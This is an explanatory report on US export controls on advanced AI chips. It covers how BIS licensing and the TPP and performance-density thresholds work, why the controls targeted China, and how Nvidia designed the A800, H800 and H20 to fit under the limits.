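# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips: How They Work, Why They Target China, and Whether They Could Serve Safety

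## What export controls are and why they reach AI chips

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The oldest export controls cover weapons, but many governments also control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radar parts, machine tools and some chemicals. Since October 2022 the United States has treated the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) as dual-use items. Companies need a license to sell them to China or to certain other countries, a list that has changed several times.

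An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the arithmetic AI requires very fast. Nvidia's are the best known. Developers link thousands of them in data centers, and people in the field call the resulting computing power "compute".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, has no expiration date, unlike the statutes before it. BIS uses those powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it can change quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments first.

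### One sale, step by step

Suppose a distributor in California has an order for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from an internet company in Shanghai. Under *Part 732*, BIS's guide to the EAR, the distributor's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last is meant to cover people who finance or ship goods for weapons programs.

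The distributor first has to know whether the EAR cover the item. They nearly always do. BIS's *Part 734* says they cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value (25% for most destinations, 10% for a few embargoed ones), and some goods made abroad using US technology or tools. But an item can be covered without needing an export license. For example, a toaster in Ohio is "subject to the EAR" but can be shipped to France without a license.

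Exporters then classify their own goods using BIS's Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code. BIS (2022) created the two codes that matter most here: 3A090 for advanced chips, which it defined by performance, and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. Exporters can ask BIS for a ruling, but a company that gets the code wrong still breaks the law if it ships without a required license.

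The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry on the list has a reason for control, which for AI chips is "regional stability". For most goods, the exporter looks up that reason on a grid called the Country Chart, where an X beside the country means that a license is required. For AI chips, BIS instead names the destinations directly, using its lettered country groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security and missile concerns. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules in force since November 19, 2026. AI chips need a license for all three groups and also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Qualifying US-headquartered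 customers in those five countries are exempt. The Shanghai order therefore needs a license, while an order from Germany would not need one based on destination alone.

Either the buyer or the intended use can trigger a license requirement, even for EAR99 goods. The best-known instrument is the Entity List. It names people and organizations that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 142 additions in 2025.

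BIS can still license sales to a listed firm. By its own count, the agency granted over 2,100 such licenses under President Biden and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, though the report giving these figures was meant to make its current leadership look better than its predecessors. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed firms, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027.

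If any of these tests means a license is required, the distributor can check for a license exception, which is a standing permission written into the EAR. Exceptions rarely help when the license is required because of the buyer or the intended use. If none is available, the distributor has to apply for a license.

### Who decides

BIS's *Part 750* sets deadlines for the review. BIS has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

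If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board, with the same deadlines, and finally to the President. All the stages add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit, but the clock stops while officials check on the buyer abroad, seek assurances from a foreign government or negotiate conditions with the applicant.

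BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. That average covers every kind of controlled good, so it is of little use to an exporter of AI chips. US technology exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the think tank CSIS, report that reviews are getting longer and that it is harder to find out where an application stands.

Staffing is probably part of the explanation. According to GAO, the side of BIS that reviews applications and writes the regulations had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, even though the government added sweeping controls on Russia and China during that period. The 2025 caseload amounts to about 140 applications for each 2024 position, including positions held by people who don't process applications. GAO also found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant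 information and sometimes did not consult them before removing license conditions they had agreed on.

The license review policy, which BIS sets for each kind of item and destination, determines how willing reviewers are to approve an application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its merits. AI chips for China fell under a presumption of denial from 2022. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review, on conditions. The California distributor must certify, among other things, that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export.

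### Export, reexport, transfer

The Shanghai order is an export in the everyday sense, a shipment out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another, such as when a Malaysian company sells its US chips to a buyer in China. An *in-country transfer* is a change in a covered item's user or use within one foreign country.

These labels can determine the outcome of a license application. The January 2026 policy covers only exports from the United States. If the same H200 is in a warehouse in Singapore and its owner wants to send it to the same company in Shanghai, the shipment is a reexport, and under that policy BIS still presumes denial.

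The fourth term, *deemed export*, refers to releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing a foreign engineer the design or describing it aloud counts as a release. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS wrote in 2022 that its new regional-stability license requirement for chips did not apply to deemed exports, even though many people who work in US chip design are foreign citizens.

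All four definitions concern things that move or knowledge that passes to a person. Renting time on a chip that stays in place fits none of them well, which is why BIS (2026) presented its November rule on data centers as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

### Why chips and not data, algorithms or people

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A government that wants to limit what foreign developers can do could in principle restrict any of these, but the first three are poor targets.

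Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner may never notice. BIS also places published information, fundamental research and ordinary university teaching outside the EAR, so the rules don't cover a training method in a public paper. However, the Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025, created a control-list entry for the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers that make up a finished model. BIS never enforced the plan, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Skilled people change jobs and go home, and they take what they know with them.

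Export controls can reach AI chips because chips are physical objects, each in one place at a time. They come from a small number of factories and pass through companies that keep invoices. A leading developer also needs far more of them than a smuggler could carry in a suitcase. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gathered public records on 500 large AI computing systems. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to the US company xAI and contained 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew as much power as 250,000 households. In January 2019, the most chips in any of the leading systems was 27,648.

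Chips can be counted as they leave the factory, but are much harder to count afterwards. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing databases and the web, and estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Of what they found, the United States hosted about 75% and China 15%. They also point out that a system's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it, since many owners rent theirs out over the internet.

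The second is that newer chips provide more compute. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a job that needs 10,000 of today's best chips would need about 5,000 of the best chips available 17 months later. Regulators who count chips or set a fixed performance threshold are therefore using a measure that goes out of date as chips improve.

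### A supply chain with few doors

Chips are also easier to control because so few companies can make them. The work passes through several stages, usually in different countries.

| Stage | Main firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC; Samsung and Intel on a smaller scale | Taiwan; South Korea, United States |
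| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

Making an AI chip starts with design. AI work consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so designers lay out thousands of small units that do this in parallel. Nvidia leads in design by a wide margin. Pilz and colleagues found that a single Nvidia model, the H100, supplied more than half of the computing performance in their dataset by July 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance. Google designs its own chips and publishes little about how many it has, so any estimate of Nvidia's share is probably a bit high.

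Nvidia designs these chips but has no factory to make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using processes tailored to Nvidia's products. TSMC in turn depends on toolmakers. Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that can do this.

High-bandwidth memory is the less well-known bottleneck. It consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and three companies dominate its production. It has become so valuable because memory has not kept up with processors, which sit idle while they wait for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that processors doubled in speed about every year and a half, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

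The number of firms that can perform a step matters more to a regulator than their market shares, which shift every quarter. Because only three companies make the memory and one supplies the key machine, a government can control a world market by persuading or compelling a handful of companies. But several of them are not American. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia and Applied Materials, but to reach ASML and Tokyo Electron it must either apply its own law abroad or persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to act. BIS concedes in its annual report that US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment still do not match.

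### Training and running a model

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In *training*, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights until it performs well. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request is small and can go to any data center with spare capacity, but the total becomes very large once millions of people or large numbers of automated agents send requests all day.

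Training is the more conspicuous of the two because it has traditionally required one huge system in one place. But Pilz and colleagues expect that power shortages may push developers to spread a single training run across several sites.

Some US measures single out AI training, while others cover both training and inference. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned exporters that knowing an advanced chip will be used to train AI models can trigger the EAR's end-use rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). Under the January 2026 policy for China, a buyer that rents out its H200s must guard against unauthorized use for both training and inference. The same chip can do either job, so an exporter can't tell from the hardware how it will be used.

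## Why the controls were aimed at China

US officials had worried since at least 2015 about what China was doing with its supercomputers, and for years they responded by blacklisting particular organizations. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to all of China.

### The first targets

In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese organizations on the Entity List for their involvement with supercomputers that it believed China was using for work on nuclear explosives. In June 2019 it added five more, which were building exascale machines (able to perform a billion billion operations per second) and had military ties. In April 2021 it added another seven for supporting China's military, military modernization or weapons of mass destruction. BIS cited all three rounds in its October 2022 rule as examples of how it had already acted on such concerns. But a listing applied only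 to the organization it named, so every other company in China could still buy the same chips.

The first Trump administration also targeted companies. Its 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In 2019 the administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, on the Entity List. That did much less damage than officials had promised. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't US exports, Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025). In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop TSMC in Taiwan from making chips for Huawei.

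It also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the aim was to keep Huawei and SMIC from designing or making 5G chips, or any chips more advanced than the 10-nanometer generation (smaller numbers mean newer processes).

Washington meanwhile pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* dates that block to 2019. The block had a wider effect than any listing because, without these machines, a chipmaker can't make the most advanced chips for either military or civilian customers.

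### The plan inside the White House

The idea of restricting chip exports to China as a whole took shape partly outside government. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study what AI meant for US security, recommended export controls on China and said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of it in advanced chips. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, told The Wire China that his team saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the Huawei measures had shown the government had the legal tools to use it.

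Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to control chips and the tools for making them. They did this work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Jason Matheny then ran. By 2021 all four and McGuire were working for President Biden.

Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the administration developed the controls. The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, believed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power. If so, a modest restriction early on would make a large difference later, and delaying it would greatly reduce its effect. The Pentagon added that China's military was catching up. Cabinet-level officials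 approved a strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and the staff had a first set of controls ready by the end of the year.

Treasury officials objected to the controls. They expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and thought the United States would have more leverage if China still relied on American technology. They also thought cutting off the chips would push Beijing to build its own industry. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. The NSC staff answered that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American suppliers, so China's dependence wouldn't last. Biden sided with the NSC staff but told them to keep the controls narrow.

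The Wire China reports that he had signed off by early 2022. Officials then spent months trying to get Japan and the Netherlands to go along, while Nvidia prepared to begin full production of the H100. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. One official told Chivvis that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China and Russia.

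### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the change publicly three weeks before the rule appeared. Until then, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States had refused to export chips to China when they were designed or likely to be used for military purposes, or when the sale would weaken America's advantage in technologies with possible military uses. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he called this a "sliding scale", on which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Now, he said, for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...".

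If US companies release a fifth generation of a chip and the goal is a two-generation lead, officials can let China buy the third generation now and the fourth next year. If the goal is the largest possible lead, a chip doesn't become exportable just because a better one exists. Chivvis gives a technical reason for the change in goal. Older chips remain useful for training AI because a developer who will accept the cost and the electricity bill can combine enough of them to match the computing power of newer ones.

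Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export control system from 2010 to 2017, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Chhabra, by then the NSC's senior director for technology, saw it more as a return to older practice. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that the Western export controls of the Cold War had never aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. That idea arose after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable enemy.

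The new goal applied only to some technologies. A week before the rule, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra said it made no sense to restrict something that China could copy overnight or buy from a company in another country instead. He said chipmaking equipment was the clearest example of a technology that was hard to replicate.

### The reasons BIS gave

The 2022 rule opens with BIS's concerns about China. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030 and, according to BIS, was already using advanced computing in its armed forces. BIS lists uses in faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and other electronic warfare. BIS also cites weapons design, because supercomputers improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS's last concern is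 that China was using AI to monitor and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

BIS gave similar reasons for restricting chipmaking equipment. It quoted a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and said that if China could make these chips domestically, that alone would be against US interests.

In all of this, the danger is that the Chinese government will use AI that works as intended. BIS doesn't mention accidents or AI systems that their developers can't control in its statement of reasons. The license requirement fits that view. Under the new chip control in October 2022, a company could put ten thousand H100s in a data center in Britain without a license, however recklessly it meant to use them, while a Chinese hospital needed a license for even one.

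### Military-civil fusion

The hospital needed a license because of what US officials call military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's strategy of removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and defense industry, so that each side can use what the other develops. For example, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that large Chinese internet companies already provide the equivalent of cloud and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies, and that it would be odd if they didn't provide AI too. He thinks the companies lost any ability to refuse when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public life.

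This undermined a system that depended on knowing the user. US law already barred Americans from helping with certain foreign weapons programs, but generally only if they knew they were helping. BIS argued in 2022 that fusion made this harder to know, so it required Americans to get a license before supporting production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't determine what the chips were for. Sullivan made the same argument about the chips themselves in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, saying that the United States has no meaningful way to enforce a rule that allows one purpose and forbids another.

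He was probably right about enforcement. On the day of the chip rule, BIS added 31 organizations in China to its Unverified List of foreign parties it has been unable to check. It removed nine others after successful checks, so inspection was sometimes possible. But an inspector who confirms that a company exists and has its chips learns little about what the company will later run on them, or for whom.

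Still, military-civil fusion can't fully explain the policy. Armies also use trucks, cement and ordinary laptops, and the United States kept selling China plenty of dual-use goods. Chhabra acknowledged that such controls cause some collateral harm to civilian users, and said that how much harm to accept depends on how transformative one expects the technology to be. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule must have expected AI to be more than another useful kind of software.

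### Which motive mattered most

Military denial has the best support in the official record. It is the main reason in the rule, it matches the listings that go back to 2015, and Chivvis reports that the Pentagon pressed it inside the government. It explains the breadth of the controls less well. Chhabra said in 2025 that nuclear modeling and weapons design were true reasons, and the easiest for people to understand in 2022, but that this work didn't use chips on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, put its share of the chips at 2% at most, which sounds like a guess. Chhabra said "a big focus" at the time was language models and where they were heading.

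Buchanan gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. Research on scaling laws convinced him. These laws describe how AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. But he insists that the military reasons were true, and enough to justify the controls even for someone who didn't expect very powerful AI.

These are recollections from people with a stake in having been right. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company that campaigns for strict chip controls. But older evidence also supports their account. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. In his speech, Sullivan treated computing as a source of economic growth and scientific discovery as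 well as military strength. Analysts outside government also recognized the aim immediately. Gregory Allen, for example, titled his analysis of the rule *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

Sullivan's own account connects the two motives, suggesting that officials wanted the lead in AI largely for the sake of security. This seems the best reading of the evidence. He said in 2025 that the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor an input that it could turn into a national security advantage, by using it in a weapons system or in a very powerful AI that gave China's military and intelligence services an edge.

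Human rights played a smaller part. CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) says that they "were not an afterthought", but that national security concerns triggered the rule. BIS included human rights among its reasons for presuming denial of license applications. Sullivan has said that he supports selling AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, within limits and with good security, and that he wouldn't blacklist countries for having different values on democracy and human rights. If surveillance had been the only concern, the US would probably have listed more Chinese surveillance companies, as it had before 2022.

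Industrial advantage is harder to judge because the phrase covers two different aims. If it means helping American chip companies, the evidence that it was a motive is poor. An NSC official told Chivvis that Nvidia's lobbying against the controls was a "scorched-earth campaign", and the departments most concerned with the economy were the most doubtful about the controls. Chivvis says that makers of chipmaking equipment were generally more supportive, but The Wire China reports that the three largest American ones repeatedly wrote to Congress and federal agencies to complain. The administration had a separate policy for helping the industry, the CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for making and researching chips in the United States.

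There is more support for the claim that the controls were meant to hold back Chinese industry. *'An Act of War'* (Palmer, 2023) quotes Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, as saying that the areas in which the United States had decided China should not advance "happen to be the areas that will power future economic growth". Several people who heard Biden's instructions told The Wire China that he said to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition generally. Sullivan denies that the United States wants to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone wanted that. But officials knew they were restricting a general-purpose technology and thought this was justified despite the effect on civilians.

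### How Beijing reads the controls

The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Xi Jinping has blamed the United States for a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China (Farrell and Newman, 2023, *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*). China's first formal response included a case at the World Trade Organization (CSIS, *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*).

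China's official position has changed little since. In July 2026, as US senators prepared to add three more export control bills to the annual defense bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology and to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The statement appeals to market forces and free trade rules (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

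US officials have given Beijing some grounds for this reading. A goal of the largest possible lead sets no limit on how far ahead Washington would try to get. In the same speech, Sullivan praised the technology restrictions on Russia, imposed after its invasion of Ukraine, as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and in time weaken them on the battlefield. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder whether Washington meant to use the controls on China for the same purpose.

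Sullivan replies that withholding the best chips is a limited measure, far short of the oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, to which his interviewer compared it. He has said that changing China's government should not be a goal of US policy, and that China has its own export controls on goods where it holds the advantage. He also says that people who call the controls a dangerous provocation often call them useless, and he doubts that both can be true. Both could be true, however, if China resents the controls and gets around them.

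Later in October 2022, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would "win the battle in key core technologies" and speed up its drive for self-reliance, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Exports Controls Overdue*. The Treasury had feared this reaction. But Chhabra thinks China had decided to pursue self-reliance years earlier, when the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE.

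### The influence of people worried about AI catastrophe

Some critics see another motive behind the controls. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that "longtermists" were key players in Biden's decision to impose them. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks, and many who hold it worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The magazine's follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), said the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. It described CSET as aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps heavily with longtermism.

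Part of this is well documented. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, funded CSET. Matheny had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In 2020 he urged Congress to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Several CSET authors published arguments for chip controls and then took government jobs where they could help put them in place. Former officials confirm this, and Allen names CSET and the AI commission as the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

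The inference that the controls were a longtermist project is weaker. CSET's staff did not all share Matheny's background, and a grant from Open Philanthropy doesn't show what each author believed. Critics have also noted that BIS's language about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles resembles that of CSET's papers. But BIS cited nuclear work when it listed the supercomputer centers in 2015, four years before CSET opened. The officials also had to persuade a president, a national security adviser and several departments that had their own reasons.

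An ordinary China hawk with no concern about extinction could also share the fear that Jacobin attributes to longtermists, that advanced AI would end up "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes". That fear is about who will control the technology. The other fear, that nobody will be able to control it, gives no special reason to single out China, since an American company could lose control of its AI too.

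People who took very powerful AI seriously before most others probably mattered a good deal, because they brought to government the belief that computing power would decide who led in AI. Without that belief, the United States might well have kept adding names to the Entity List. It is hard to establish whether fear of catastrophe also privately motivated some of them, but they didn't give it as a reason, then or later. Sullivan, who supported them at the White House, said in 2025 that he takes existential questions about AI seriously but finds them "too imponderable at the moment", and prefers to work on concrete risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and lost jobs.

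Chivvis writes that the Biden administration brought AI safety into its dealings with China only late, and through diplomacy. In November 2024, two years after the chip rule, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

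## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

Once the Biden administration had decided to keep the best AI chips from China, BIS had to define them. It wrote entry 3A090 as a set of numerical limits, because a list of product names would have gone out of date whenever Nvidia released or renamed a chip. The main limits are just below the scores of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

### Speed and density

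BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip can do each second with how precise they are. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. The bit length, usually 16, 8 or 4, is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. So an exporter can multiply the operations per second on the data sheet by the bit length. A chip reaches the main limit, 4,800, with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

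A chip's advertised speed can be higher than the speed BIS counts. Nvidia advertises almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without sparsity, which is about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

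The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon. BIS measures the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters, counting only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes. This prevents a designer from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon from an older factory.

The density threshold keeps chipmakers from getting around the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could wire the four together. But each would have the same performance density as the H100, about 19, so BIS would still control it.

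BIS uses the two measures to define an upper and a lower band. The upper band, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. The lower band, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For data-center chips, the result looks like this:

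| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Neither band | Neither band | Neither band | Neither band |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Neither band | Neither band | Lower | Upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Neither band | Lower | Lower | Upper |
| 4,800 or more | Upper | Upper | Upper | Upper |

Exporters of data-center chips in the lower band can use Notified Advanced Computing, a license exception that BIS (2023) created. The exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale with the other departments. If they don't object, the exporter can ship. Data-center chips in the upper band don't qualify.

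### What counts as a data-center chip

Gaming chips do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, and BIS didn't want to require a license for every graphics card. If the seller did not design or market a chip for data centers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b apply only when its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density. Even then, the seller can use the notification procedure.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, which exceeds the threshold. For China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which has about a ninth fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is nearly 8, so it would fall in the upper band if Nvidia sold it for data centers. The classification therefore depends partly on marketing, and nothing about the chip itself prevents a buyer from putting gaming cards in a server.

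BIS also relies on manufacturers' own performance figures, using the highest value claimed in a manual or brochure. That works for Nvidia, which has an incentive to advertise speed, but less well for an unknown designer ordering chips from a factory in Taiwan. BIS therefore tells factories to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's scores or, in some cases, if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS narrowed these options in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

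### How Nvidia got around the first test

The original 2022 test, in BIS's first version of 3A090, used data transfer speed instead of density. A chip needed a license only if it scored 4,800 or more on an earlier form of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting data exchanged with its memory.

BIS looked at the links between chips because chips that train a model together must keep sending each other partial results, and slow links leave expensive processors waiting. It was targeting chips that were both fast and good at working in large groups.

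But a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so Nvidia could keep a chip's processing speed and slow its links. It made the A800, an A100 with its main links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and then the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. The test also counted each chip's connection to the rest of the computer, which added 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 for the H800, but both totals stayed below the 600 GB/s limit. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a license, even though it had more than three times the processing limit.

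The slower links hampered training, but engineers could reduce the effect by rearranging the work so that chips exchanged less data. Link speed mattered much less for running a model small enough to fit on one chip.

In October 2023 BIS removed the link test from 3A090 and added a density test, which put the A800 and H800 in the upper band. In reply to a comment on link speed, BIS wrote that it was retaining that measure, but the new control text sets no limit on it. BIS also replaced the old processing formula, because exporters had pointed out that "operations" had no consistent definition in the industry. The agency considered writing a practitioner's guide to the calculation but simplified the rule instead.

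### The chips compared

The figures below use the dense speeds, memory bandwidths and main link speeds that Nvidia and AMD advertise for their server chips. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
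| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | about 9 | 6,000 | 896 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 share a die design that measures 814. The densities for AMD and Blackwell use estimated areas of about 2,400 and 1,600 square millimeters, respectively. A large error in either estimate wouldn't change the classification, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the upper band.

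The H20 is the only chip here outside both bands, and Nvidia clearly designed it with the 2023 limits in mind. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, where the wider part of the lower band begins. Below 2,400, a chip stays out of the lower band if its density is under 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia lowered the density by greatly reducing the arithmetic speed of a large die without shrinking it. BIS's formula gives the same result for a chip built with poor technology as for one built with excellent technology and then partly disabled.

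### Why the H20 was still useful

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and its links to other chips are just as fast.

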